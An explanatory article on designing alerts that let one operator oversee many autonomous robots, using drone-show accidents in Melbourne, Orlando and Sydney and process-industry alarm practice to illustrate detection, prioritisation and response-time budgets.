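# Alerts and notifications for human oversight of autonomous multi-robot systems

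## What it takes for one person to oversee many robots

A multi-robot system consists of several robots that work on related tasks under common oversight, such as delivery drones, wheeled warehouse carriers or driverless taxis. Most of the time the robots move without a human at the controls, but a person called the operator oversees them and can intervene. The operator works at a control station, which is the computer and software used to see the robots and send them commands. An alert is a signal meant to get the operator's attention when a specified condition occurs, such as a battery falling below 20 percent.

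An alert only adds to what someone steering a single robot can already see, but someone responsible for a hundred robots is rarely looking at any particular one. Without an alert, they may have no reason to act. At a drone show in Melbourne, for example, conditions passed a safe limit without triggering an alert.

Robot fleets are now used for campus and hospital deliveries, warehouse work and searches for missing people, among other tasks, according to *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026). The number of robots per person varies widely. Since September 2025, police pilots in Las Vegas have each been allowed to oversee up to four drones at once, according to Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues* (2026), sponsored content from the drones' maker about flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000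 robotaxis, or roughly one agent for 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) gives 174 ground and air vehicles under one person as the state of the art. In aviation, NASA calls such arrangements m:N operations, with m remote pilots for N aircraft. These ratios don't establish how many robots one person can handle well, which depends on how often the robots need help and for how long.

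### From steering to supervising

A pilot who flies a drone by hand is part of the control loop. When the drone drifts left, the pilot sees it, steers right, and keeps watching and correcting. US rules for small civil drones still default to one aircraft per person. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, summarises the rules as barring anyone without a waiver from flying, serving as pilot in command of, or acting as visual observer for more than one aircraft at a time.

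Overseeing many robots requires what engineers call supervisory control. In the definition NASA uses, the human sets subgoals from time to time and a computer closes the inner control loop. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) divides the operator's work into five functions that usually follow one another in a cycle: planning a task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring the computer's actions, intervening when the plan is complete or the computer needs help, and learning from the experience. A warehouse operator might plan the order in which carriers clear a loading bay, enter the plan, follow its progress, free a carrier that has jammed against a pallet, and close off that corner the next day. Only the intervention resembles steering a robot directly. Because this work does not generally need constant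 attention, one person can run several cycles at once, much as an air traffic controller can handle many aircraft because pilots fly them.

In *GURU*, the operator handles mission intent, constraints, exceptions and authorisation, while the aircraft handle their own motion and coordination. Barca supports keeping a person involved because an operator can change the goals, reason about situations that the robots' software does not cover, supply information that the robots' sensors do not pick up, correct failures, and take responsibility for high-risk decisions. Most of the time the operator is "on the loop", supervising. When something goes wrong, they may have to step "into the loop" and make low-level decisions, and something has to prompt them to do so.

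Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The problems that reach the operator therefore tend to be the ones nobody knew how to automate.

### Why nobody can watch every robot

Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars. If each agent instead tried to watch an equal share of the fleet, 43 cars, all of them on the road, for five seconds per car, each car would go unwatched for three and a half minutes between glances. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers nearly three kilometres in that time. Shorter glances would speed up the round but leave less time to notice anything. Putting all the camera feeds on one screen is of limited help because people solve one problem at a time, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, and the other problems form a queue.

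Even a person watching a single screen would eventually fail at this. Bainbridge concluded from earlier vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Reliable robots make the problem worse because they give the operator less to see. Bainbridge argued that it is humanly impossible to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do it.

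Some faults would escape even a rested operator watching a single robot. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a robot with a slightly miscalibrated direction sensor, whose position error grows so gradually that the operator may not notice until performance is already poor. Automatic control can also mask a fault. If one wheel of a carrier begins to drag, the motor controller supplies more current to maintain the carrier's speed until the motor reaches its limit. An operator who checks the speed sees nothing wrong until the carrier breaks down. Bainbridge called this camouflage and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

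### Management by exception

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways operators work in mature deployments. Under continuous monitoring, the operator watches camera feeds for long stretches and uses them to decide when to step in. Under management by exception, the robots work on their own and the system calls the operator when something needs a human.

Management by exception also has a narrower meaning, based on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues reproduce. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, which researchers call management by consent. At level 6, management by exception in the narrow sense, the computer goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. In the broad sense, which is the one that matters for fleets, the operator can attend to something else unless the system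 sends an alert.

Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, argue that once robots can report their own abnormal conditions, such as being unable to move, the operator no longer has to look for failures and can serve more robots. The robots' requests then form a queue for the operator to serve. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of alarms on control of robot teams*, call this "annunciator driven supervisory control", a control-room term, and describe it as a widely used way to direct human attention to systems otherwise beyond an operator's capabilities.

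Under pure management by exception, the operator depends entirely on the alerts. A person who watches continuously can miss an alert and still notice that a drone has stopped, but an operator who relies only on alerts will not intervene if none comes, however skilled they are. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system itself is not working. The operator probably will not, because operators stop checking automatic equipment that has run acceptably for a long time.

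In practice many operators do some of both. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a workstation for pilots of the drone delivery company Wing. One monitor shows the drones in flight and the weather, and the other shows nearby crewed aircraft and a message channel. The pilot has to spot an approaching aircraft on the traffic display and decide whether to pause operations. Much of this work is watching the airspace and the weather, which all the drones share, so it doesn't grow with the fleet, but nobody can also watch the condition of each drone's motors this way.

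Robots can also respond to trouble automatically by holding, landing or stopping without waiting for a human. Bainbridge favoured this approach where shutting down is simple and cheap, and thought it necessary for failures that unfold within a few seconds. It greatly reduces the operator's workload, but alerts are still needed because a stopped carrier blocks an aisle and a hovering drone runs down its battery. Alerts matter most when a person has time to help but not time to find the problem unaided. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. An operator called away from another task has no such preparation and must rely on what the alert and the screen provide.

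### Alerts and other messages

A control station shows much besides alerts. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes between displays of the robots' status and plans, which let operators infer what needs doing, and warning systems, which detect a critical event and call attention to it by sight, sound or touch.

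| Message | Seeks the operator's attention? | Does the robot wait for an answer? | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Yes | Not necessarily | A tone and a banner: a carrier has left its permitted zone |
| Request for help | Yes | Yes | A carrier stops at an unreadable shelf label and asks a human to confirm the shelf |
| Status display | No | No | A column of battery levels that the operator can consult |
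| Log entry | No | No | A line in a file that a technician reads after the shift |

Designers and operators can easily disagree about where a status display ends and an alert begins. A number that turns red on a page the operator seldom opens is a status display, because the operator has to go and look for it, though it may look like a warning to the person who programmed it. The word "report" is also ambiguous, so a purchaser who asks only that the system "report" a low battery could receive any of the four.

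### The five links of the alert channel

The alert channel is the whole path from a condition in the world to a person able to act on it. Suppose one operator oversees 200 carriers in a warehouse. The brakes of carrier 117 have worn, so it now needs 1.4 metres to stop, while the safe limit is 1.0 metre. This is an exceedance, a measured value beyond a stated safe limit. The operator could take the carrier out of service with one click if five links in this path work.

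1. Something has to detect the condition. Suppose that carrier 117 measures its speed but no software works out its stopping distance. The system then has nothing to report.
2. A rule has to class the condition as worth reporting. Suppose that the software does calculate the 1.4 metres but treats all brake data as maintenance records. The result becomes a log entry for Friday's review.
3. The message has to travel to the control station. Suppose that the carrier sends it from between steel racks, where the radio signal fails, and never sends it again.
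4. The control station has to present the message. Suppose that a small icon turns from green to amber on the page for the north hall while the operator has the south hall open.
5. The operator has to understand the message and act on it. Suppose that the banner reads "BRK 117 DEV" and comes with the same tone as the routine brake test every morning. The operator clicks it away.

In the first four cases the operator gets no sign that the brakes might be faulty. In the fifth a message appeared, but afterwards the screen was quiet again and the operator still believed the brakes worked. A quiet screen can therefore mean that all is well or that any one of five links has broken, and the operator cannot tell which. Mitchell and colleagues identify a separate kind of delay, in which a vehicle waits because the operator does not realise it needs attention, and put it at anything from seconds to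 minutes. For carrier 117 the delay lasts until someone notices the fault or the carrier hits something.

The breaks look alike but need different repairs. A louder tone will not help if no software calculates the stopping distance, nor will better brake sensing if a rule sends the result to a file. Even if each of the five links works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole channel works only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), and the operator misses nearly one condition in four. A heartbeat is a short message that each robot sends at a fixed interval, so a missing one shows that the robot or its link has failed. In the other four cases, it would not have revealed the worn brakes, because carrier 117 would have kept sending it on time.

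### Faults of one robot, of the group, and from a common cause

Worn brakes are a fault in carrier 117 itself, and in principle the carrier can report them. When a robot does not report its fault, or cannot because it has lost power, the fault is silent and something else has to detect it.

A group fault is a failure in how robots work together, even though each robot is in working order. For example, two carriers may each wait for the other to pass at a crossing, or search drones may leave a strip of ground unsearched because each drone's software has assigned it to a neighbour. The robots' self-checks all come back normal. Chien and colleagues found such faults a basic obstacle to alarms for robot teams, because designers have trouble defining which team states are abnormal. Alarms can rely on reports from individual robots instead if the robots work largely independently, but if they coordinate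 closely, some component has to compare them with one another.

A common-cause fault has a single cause, such as wind or a bad software update, that affects many robots at once. It may produce eighty alerts that look like separate problems, or none if the same cause has disabled the radio link. Barca lists the ability of other robots to take over a failed robot's work as one of the advantages of swarms, but that advantage shrinks when the replacements have the same fault. A single robot's fault can also look like a failure of the whole hall. For example, one carrier stuck in a narrow aisle can make every carrier behind it report a blocked path.

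### Swarms and pre-programmed groups

In the broad sense, a swarm is any multi-robot system that an operator commands as a group. Many roboticists reserve the word for robots that sense and communicate locally and coordinate among themselves without central control. Barca observes that human oversight of such a swarm probably requires some centralisation and some view of its overall state. A drone show whose aircraft fly pre-programmed paths is not a swarm in this strict sense. Warehouse carriers and robotaxis are usually not swarms even in the broad sense, because each has its own task and the operator deals with them one at a time.

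When a robot follows a pre-programmed path, a file contains its correct position at every moment. Software can compare that with the robot's actual position and raise an alert when the gap passes a limit. Robots that coordinate among themselves have no such file. If they bunch up or spread out, they may be avoiding an obstacle or have a fault, and an operator may need to know what their sensors registered to tell which.

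Barca sorts the methods of controlling a swarm into four classes. An operator can select a ready-made behaviour, change parameters in the control software, alter the environment (for instance with virtual beacons that attract or repel the robots), or steer one or a few leaders that the rest follow. Changing parameters has an indirect effect because it works through the robots' interactions. Selecting a behaviour places little demand on the communications network, but the operator then relies on the robots for everything else and needs an alert when the behaviour fails. Barca warns that an adversary can attack the leaders, and a leader's faults can also spread to its followers, so a leader should probably have its own alerts.

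Barca also describes four levels of swarm autonomy: full autonomy, two forms of semi-autonomy, and manual operation. Management by exception matches "machine-oriented semi-autonomy", in which the swarm mostly acts alone and informs the operator of important events. In the human-oriented form, the swarm often relies on instructions. The operator, the software, or both together can change the level during a mission. When the software changes it, it should report the change, because otherwise an operator may wait for questions that the robots will no longer send.

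Most of the interfaces in Barca's review were for people near their robots, although Barca expects remote operation to be the norm. Remote operators face communication delays that make it hard to know a swarm's current state, and in military use, jamming can cut the link altogether. Barca found few solutions validated in large real-world deployments and no interface that tolerates long delays.

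## The Melbourne drone accident: a safe limit exceeded without an alert

On the evening of 14 July 2023, the operator, the Australian Traffic Network, launched 500 drones from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands. They were to fly out over Victoria Harbour, draw patterns of light before a football match and land about ten minutes later. Instead, 427 went into the water, and divers recovered 236 of those.

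The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates such accidents to improve safety, without assigning blame. Its report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) draws on a recording of the control station's screen and the conversation around it, so investigators could compare what was on the screen with what the crew noticed, almost second by second.

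Each drone weighed 725 grams and flew its own pre-programmed path, at times about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. None had sensors for avoiding the others, so safety depended on every drone keeping to its planned position and timing. The manufacturer, Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 metres per second (15.6 knots, or 29 km/h). The flight crew consisted of a pilot in command, who worked at the control station's laptop, and a copilot.

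### The flight

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot commands the launch |
| 18:30:25 | The wind speed on the screen reaches the 8 m/s limit |
| 18:30:35 | The wind speed on the screen is 9.9 m/s, and 85 drones show errors |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot calls out more than 50 "out of position" errors |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
| 18:31:11 | The drones start moving to the show area, as programmed |
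| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top of the formation falling into one another |
| 18:31:36 | The copilot says to pause the show |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot sends a command to hold position, which fails because no drones are selected |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches all connected drones, and the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:15 | The pilot counts ten autopilot failures |
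| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The control station loses its link to almost 400 drones |

The ATSB gives two slightly different counts of the early errors. The second count has 45 drones with errors 15 seconds after the first take-off, and another 78 in the next half minute. By either count, a large part of the swarm was out of position before it left the launch area.

A quadcopter holds its position in wind by leaning into the wind, which leaves less thrust to keep it up. Damoda's analysis of the flight logs showed motors at full throttle and drones pitched by as much as 53 degrees. At that angle only about 60 percent of the thrust points upward (cos 53° ≈ 0.6). As the swarm moved out over the water, the wind speed on the screen rose from 8.3 to 18.5 m/s in 40 seconds. Most of the drones followed the hold command, but their motors could not keep them both in place and in the air. They sank into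 the harbour while the screen still listed them as holding.

The pilot had few good options by then. Recalling the whole swarm at once would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones could not detect each other. When the copilot asked at 18:32:40 whether the drones could land, the pilot answered that they were offline and impossible to select. The last working drone returned just under ten minutes after the launch command.

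The wind limit also protected people on shore. The operating company calculated how far spectators had to be from the show by assuming a drone at full speed with a tailwind at the limit. The company's rules required at least 70 metres for this show, but the pilot had set an estimated 47 to 54. The ATSB calculated that with a tailwind of twice the limit, the distance should have been more than 100 metres. When the wind exceeded the limit unnoticed, the safety zone would therefore have been too small even if the pilot had set it correctly.

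### What was on the screen

The screen showed the wind speed in its upper right corner throughout the flight. Damoda had added this readout in version 3 of its control software, which the operating company received with a second batch of drones around April 2023. The software estimated the wind at each drone from its tilt, its motor speeds and the gap between its planned and actual positions, and displayed the highest estimate.

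When the value passed 8 m/s, the control station gave no visual, audible or tactile alert. Neither crew member knew that the readout existed, and the pilot learned of it only afterwards, while going over the accident with a colleague. The company's manual assigned the copilot to watch the sky for other aircraft and for drones flying away, which left only the pilot, who was busy, to notice the number in the corner.

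The control station also showed errors for individual drones. Each affected drone had a box on the screen with its number, its error codes and its current flight mode. The software coloured the boxes by what the pilot had to do:

| Code | Meaning | Expected response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKF | Autopilot failure | Pilot returns the drone to the launch site immediately | Red |
| W | Problem with a waypoint | Pilot returns the drone to the launch site immediately | Red |
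| B | Low battery | Drone returns automatically | Orange |
| F | Drone has crossed the geofence, the programmed boundary of the flight area | Drone returns automatically, and its motors shut down if it stays outside | Orange |
| T | Drone is more than 0.8 m from its planned position | Pilot monitors, and intervenes only if the gap keeps growing | Blue |
| S | Drone is not at its planned position ("static") | Same as for T | Blue |

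Ranking T errors as least urgent is reasonable for a single drone. If a gust pushes it a metre off its path, it can recover without help, so there is no reason to interrupt the pilot. In Melbourne, up to 397 drones reported T errors at the same time. Each got the colour for the least urgent category, and nothing combined them into one alert about the swarm. The boxes also did not all fit on the screen, so at 18:30:35 the error type was visible for only 20 of the 85 drones with errors.

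The software could interrupt the pilot with a pop-up that appeared over the other windows and that the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else. Damoda used it for problems communicating with several drones, such as data failing to upload or a command failing to reach them, but not for wind or for hundreds of drones being out of position.

The crew noticed the errors, and the copilot called them out within half a minute of the launch command, but they did not know the cause. A T error looks the same whether wind, bad satellite positioning or magnetic interference has moved the drone. The company had expected some magnetic interference at this wharf, where steel in the concrete had apparently disturbed another company's show. According to the ATSB, neither crew member connected the errors with the wind limit. The software detected that the wind had exceeded the limit, but no rule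 classed this as a reason to interrupt the pilot, and the messages that did reach the crew described a symptom rather than the cause.

### How the crew came to launch

The crew had worried about the wind all afternoon. They measured it with a handheld instrument at ground level. In the last 40 minutes, most readings were between 11 and 14 knots, just under the limit, with stronger gusts. The forecast for Essendon Airport, about 11 kilometres away, was gusts of 28 knots. At 18:17 the pilot questioned what conditions would be like at the show's altitude. The copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock.

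Nobody measured the wind again in the 13 minutes before launch. The company's checklist called for a reading every five minutes during the last half hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity". The last item on the pre-flight checklist concerned the pilot's confidence, and the pilot answered "terrified". The copilot said the wind had died off, and the pilot launched a minute later.

The pilot could have measured the wind better by first flying a single "weather drone" through the show area, an option the company had added to its wind management plan five weeks earlier. The ATSB thought it highly likely that such a drone would have met the same wind as the swarm. The wind readout needs at least one active drone, so the flight would also have given it a value. But the pilot did not know about this option. The company had attached the plan to a document that crews seldom consulted and had not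 added the option to its checklists.

The pilot was also overloaded. The show had to be moved because the mast of a moored boat stood in the drones' path, and the pilot had never used the software function for this. A colleague who was to help by phone called back eight minutes late. Moving the show took up 18 of the last 30 minutes, although someone familiar with the function could have finished in about five. The copilot had flown one show in the previous six months, so the pilot also took on some of the copilot's work, including dealing with the client and the support crew.

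Several people also wanted the show to go ahead. The port authority had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes and, according to the company, had refused a later slot. The client was waiting for a decision, and the company's new chief executive had come to see the swarm for the first time. The copilot, who kept saying conditions were suitable, was the company's chief remote pilot and so senior to the person formally in command. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind.

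The crew did not know about the readout, although at least one other company pilot did. When version 3 of the software arrived, Damoda supplied installation guidance and described some of the changes, and the company's pilots tried it out themselves. They had no formal training on it, and nobody checked that they all knew the same features. Under the company's rules, a recently checked pilot could have flown for up to two years before anyone tested their knowledge of the new version.

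### What the ATSB concluded about the missing alert

The ATSB listed seven contributing factors, including the decision to launch near the wind limit, the lack of a wind check at height, the pilot's workload, the pressure to perform and the fact that neither crew member knew about the readout. It listed the missing alert separately under "other factors that increased risk", because the missing alert did not meet its definition of a contributing factor for this accident. It also classed the missing alert as a "safety issue", meaning a characteristic of an organisation or system that could affect the safety of future operations.

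The ATSB reasoned that an alert would have had to draw the crew's attention to a readout they had never heard of and make clear that the wind was over the limit. Because no such alert existed, investigators could not determine whether it would have done both, so they did not count its absence as a contributing factor. They also did not count the lack of formal training, although they did count the crew's lack of knowledge, which training might have corrected.

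The ATSB's summary suggests a causal link that is not in the detailed findings. It mentions the missing alert and then begins the next paragraph with "Consequently".

The ATSB was arguably too cautious here. A message such as "Wind 9.9 m/s, limit 8 m/s" would make sense to a pilot who had never noticed the readout. Both crew members said they would have ended the show if they had known the wind was over the limit, and an alert could have reached them more than half a minute before the drones left the launch area.

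However, people are not very reliable judges of what they would have done, and some of the crew's behaviour suggests an alert might not have changed their actions. They launched knowing that the wind was probably worse at height than on the ground. After the pilot warned that drones might fall, 38 seconds passed before the first attempt to stop them. The accident is strong evidence that a crew can miss an exceeded limit shown on their screen, but weaker evidence that an alert would have saved the drones.

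### The recommendation to the manufacturer

Damoda said that flight crews should actively monitor the wind readout, and that the pilot was responsible for testing the wind and should have known it could be stronger at height. The pilot did know this and launched anyway, which gives Damoda's view some support, but it is a weak argument against an alert. The ATSB answered that an alert makes an operator more likely to notice a value, especially under high workload, and pointed to crewed aircraft, which must have an airspeed indicator and commonly have a stall warning as well.

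With its final report of 15 July 2025, the ATSB formally recommended that Damoda add an active alert for winds above the limit. Damoda had said during the investigation that this was technically possible and under discussion, but had not committed to it.

Damoda told the ATSB on 7 April 2026 that it had developed the alert, and released it in a software update on 20 April, according to the ATSB's (2025) entry on the safety issue, which the bureau has since updated. Pop-ups appear in three stages as the wind rises, and the pilot has to acknowledge them. The ATSB closed the issue as adequately addressed on 23 April 2026, two years and nine months after the accident.

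It is unclear whether the first pop-up appears early enough to warn the pilot before the wind reaches the safe limit. The ATSB describes the function once as pop-ups at increasing thresholds and once as a pop-up when the wind exceeds the safe limit. In Melbourne the wind more than doubled in 40 seconds. All three pop-ups might have appeared in that time, and the pilot would have had to click on each one while trying to select drones and stop them. The entry does not mention a trial with pilots.

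The ATSB also recommended that the operating company set up a process to ensure that all pilots understand future software changes before they fly with them. The company had already documented every feature it could identify in the current software, which the ATSB welcomed but did not think sufficient. The recommendation was still open in May 2026, according to a separate ATSB (2025) entry. The new wind alert is itself a software change, so a pilot who has never heard of it could be surprised when it first pops up during a show.

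The company also made changes that do not depend on the screen. It now flies single drones to test the wind before a show, has two pilots with regulatory approval at every show, and sets several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. It also restricts outside contact with the crew in the critical phases before launch.

### Orlando, December 2024

An accident at a show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 differed from the one in Melbourne, where the screen showed the problem but nobody looked at it. In Orlando the screen looked normal although the drones were not ready to fly. The company Sky Elements had set out 500 drones beside Lake Eola. Soon after take-off, in a light wind of 6 knots, drones collided, and one struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

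According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones would not accept their launch data during preparations. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the show, and then rebooted the fleet. After the reboot, all but two drones showed green on all systems, and the crew removed those two. At lift-off the drones did not rise in even layers. It later turned out that the file of final flight paths had not been sent to the drones and that the centre of the show was out of line.

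The final report followed on 15 September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths and several crossed during take-off. The pilot had also entered the show's heading about 7 degrees off, which moved the flight area some 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the pilot adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. The geofence buffer on the laptop was 5 metres, although the company had reduced its standard to 1 metre twelve days earlier.

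According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), which cites the final report, the pilot lost control of 43 drones. The one that hit the boy had reached 66 miles per hour, crossed the geofence and was travelling at about 45 when it struck him. The pilot let the rest of the show run, judging that intervening could create more hazards, and the remaining drones landed safely.

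The green status appeared while the flight-path file was missing and the centre was in the wrong place, so it cannot have depended on either. It presumably meant only that the drones had passed whatever checks the software ran. The NTSB did not address in its preliminary report whether the software could have warned the pilot. According to WDBO, the NTSB criticised the company in its final report for having no formal process for a second, independent check of the settings.

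In principle, software could do part of that check. A show drone has a satellite position while it is on the ground, and the control station has the position where the drone's path should begin. Software could easily detect a 5-metre gap between the two across the whole grid. An alert before launch would also have been much more useful than one in flight, because the crew could simply have delayed the launch. The pilot told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference.

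Sky Elements has since introduced signed checklists, independent verification of the show's settings, locked flight settings, and a second certified pilot at every show, according to FOX 35 Orlando. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, suspended a remote pilot's licence for safety violations during the show.

### Sydney, May 2026

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a show at the Vivid Sydney festival that used up to 1,000. The cause has not been established. The ATSB said at the time that it was gathering information, but it does not appear to have published a report by early December 2026.

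The only detailed explanation comes from SkyMagic, which operated the drones. In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the company blamed an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency after take-off, which made the drones' positions less accurate and caused some to begin landing automatically. SkyMagic said the pilots immediately stopped the fleet in the air, assessed the situation and brought the unaffected drones home.

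Accounts also differ on how close the drones came to people. Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour* reports the festival's statement that, to its knowledge, no drones had landed outside the exclusion zone. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* thought the drones were well outside their flying zone and saw one fall within metres of people.

If SkyMagic's account is right, the pilots learned of the problem early enough to save most of the fleet. In its statement, the company did not say whether they learned of it from an alert or from watching the drones fall.

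## Choosing what the robots must report, and how early

Damoda's control station interrupted the pilot in Melbourne when a command failed to reach the drones, but not when the wind passed the safe limit. Designers can easily leave this kind of gap if they start from the error messages their software already produces. It is better to start from the harm that could occur, then ask what a person could do about it and how long they would have.

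Engineers at chemical plants and refineries also have to choose alerts, which they call "alarms", and they do so through a process called alarm rationalisation. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, describes how a team reviews potential alarms against agreed principles, selects some, and documents the reason for each.

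### From hazards to a list of alerts

A team building the list for a robot fleet could work in this order:

1. Go through the mission phase by phase and list what could injure someone, destroy robots or stop the work. Include group faults and common causes, which a review of one robot at a time will miss.
2. For each hazard, find the earliest condition that software could recognise. For drones falling into a harbour, this might be wind above the limit.
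3. Write down what happens if nobody acts, and how soon.
4. Write down what the operator should do.
5. Choose an alert, an automatic safe response, both, or only a log entry.

The IChemE Safety Centre recommends choosing alarms using hazard studies and design reviews, with a facilitator, experts from several disciplines and feedback from operators. It notes that people at existing plants often can't tell why an alarm exists. A written record prevents this. Under the International Society of Automation's ISA-18.2 standard, the team records each alarm's type, setpoint, cause, consequence and operator action. Process Online's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* adds the time to respond, which is used with the severity of the consequences to set the alarm's priority.

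The fourth step eliminates the most candidates. *Alarm Management Services*, by the consultancy exida, explains that an alarm under ISA-18.2 must tell the operator, rather than an engineer or manager, about something abnormal that requires a timely response. Crossing a limit can still trigger an automatic action or a log entry without raising an alarm. "Carrier 40 has finished charging" fails this test because it is normal, and "the motor on carrier 12 is wearing" probably fails because it is a matter for a technician.

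*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is slightly less strict. It reserves alarms for conditions that need timely "assessment or action" and requires a defined response for each alarm. Checking a camera would therefore count as a response, but being aware of something would not. If the team can only write "be aware" in the operator's column, the information belongs on a status display.

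Below is part of a list for the warehouse with 200 carriers. The limits and times are illustrative.

| Condition | If nobody acts | Operator's action | Time available | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carrier needs more than 1.0 m to stop | It may hit a person | Take it out of service | Seconds | Both: it stops, and the operator gets an alert |
| A person enters a robots-only zone | Injury | Check that the zone is clear, then restart | Under 2 seconds | Both: nearby carriers stop, and the operator gets an alert |
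| Ten carriers in one hall report wheel slip within a minute | Collisions on a wet floor | Close the hall and find the spill | Seconds | Both: carriers slow down, and the operator gets one alert for the hall |
| Two carriers wait for each other for 60 seconds | A queue spreads through the hall | Order one to back up | 5 minutes | Alert |
| A carrier drops its load in an aisle | Orders run late | Close the aisle and send someone | 5 minutes | Alert |
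| A battery falls below 20 percent | The carrier stops in an aisle | None | 20 minutes | Automatic response and log entry: it drives to a charger |
| A battery falls below 20 percent and no charger is free | The carrier stops in an aisle | Free a charger or park the carrier | 20 minutes | Alert |
| A motor draws 10 percent more current than normal | Breakdown | None this shift | Weeks | Log entry for the technician |

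Low battery appears twice because the operator needs to act only when every charger is occupied. Wheel slip appears only as a group condition because one slipping carrier can slow down by itself, while ten slipping carriers probably mean the floor is wet. Damoda's error list had no such group condition.

Robotics experts interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) said that information meant only to keep a person aware can become urgent, so a system may need a way to signal the change. For each item on a status display, the team should ask what number, duration or combination would turn it into an alert.

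Teams also tend to rate too many alerts as urgent. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that about 5 percent of the alarms operators receive should have high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. If the share of high-priority alarms is larger, either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has set the priorities wrongly. These shares come from large plants with central control rooms, so teams would have to adjust them for a robot fleet.

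### Decisions the robots make themselves

Carriers also swap tasks, choose new routes and change operating modes, usually when nothing is wrong. For each kind of decision, designers can make the robots ask first, act unless the operator vetoes it in time, act and report afterwards, or act and only record the action.

Asking first gives the operator the most control and takes the most time. If each of the 200 carriers changes task every ten minutes, the operator has 20 changes to approve each minute. At three seconds each, approvals would take all of the operator's time. With a veto, the operator does not have to answer, but every action still waits for the veto period to end. If the operator is looking elsewhere, the action goes ahead unreviewed, so a veto offers little protection in a fleet that relies on management by exception.

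Reporting an action afterwards doesn't delay the robots, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible mistakes, such as dropping a parcel in the wrong garden. Each report also takes some of the operator's attention. Logging the action without notifying the operator avoids this, but the operator may still think carrier 40 is in the north hall an hour after it left.

Most task swaps and detours only need to be recorded, with the current assignments shown on a status display. A swap should trigger an alert if it leaves an urgent order without a robot. A delivery drone should request approval before rerouting across a crowded park, if it can wait safely. If waiting is dangerous, the drone should act and report at once.

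Changes of operating mode need more care because they can change what the operator has to do. Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, and ten concern notice of mode changes. A NASA standard requires notice when the mode of a safety-critical operation changes. The FAA requires the system to indicate whether a human or the system is expected to perform an operation at a given time.

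Reporting only the commanded mode is not enough. In Melbourne, the screen listed drones as holding position while they sank. A useful reporting system would compare each robot's movement with its command and produce an alert when they don't match.

### The response time budget

An alert can meet every condition above and still come too late. The response time budget is the time between the alert and the last moment at which the operator's action still helps. It starts from the time between the onset of the condition and the harm, less the time the system itself needs:

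budget = time until harm − detection − transmission − robots' reaction

The operator uses the budget to notice the alert, decide what to do and give the command. Any time left over is the margin. If the margin is negative, designers have to detect the condition earlier, speed up one of the steps or let the robots act by themselves.

Process engineers apply the same reasoning. HSE wants alarm levels that leave operators enough time to complete their response before the condition escalates, and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, an international standard, covers allowable response times. Mavridou and colleagues collected a requirement that early warnings of automation failure take account of how long the user needs to adjust. Designers therefore have to measure or assume how quickly operators can respond.

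### Would 46 seconds have been enough in Melbourne?

The wind speed on the screen reached 8 m/s at about 18:30:25, and the swarm moved off towards the harbour at 18:31:11. An alert at the 8 m/s limit could therefore have appeared up to 46 seconds before the move. The calculation below takes the move as the moment of harm and compares a quick crew with a slow one.

| Step | Quick crew | Slow crew |
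|---|---|---|
| From the wind limit to the move | 46 s | 46 s |
| Detection | −5 s | −5 s |
| Transmission | −1 s | −1 s |
| Drones' reaction | −2 s | −2 s |
| Response time budget | 38 s | 38 s |
| Noticing | −3 s | −5 s |
| Deciding | −10 s | −31 s |
| Giving a command that works | −7 s | −12 s |
| Margin | 18 s | −10 s |

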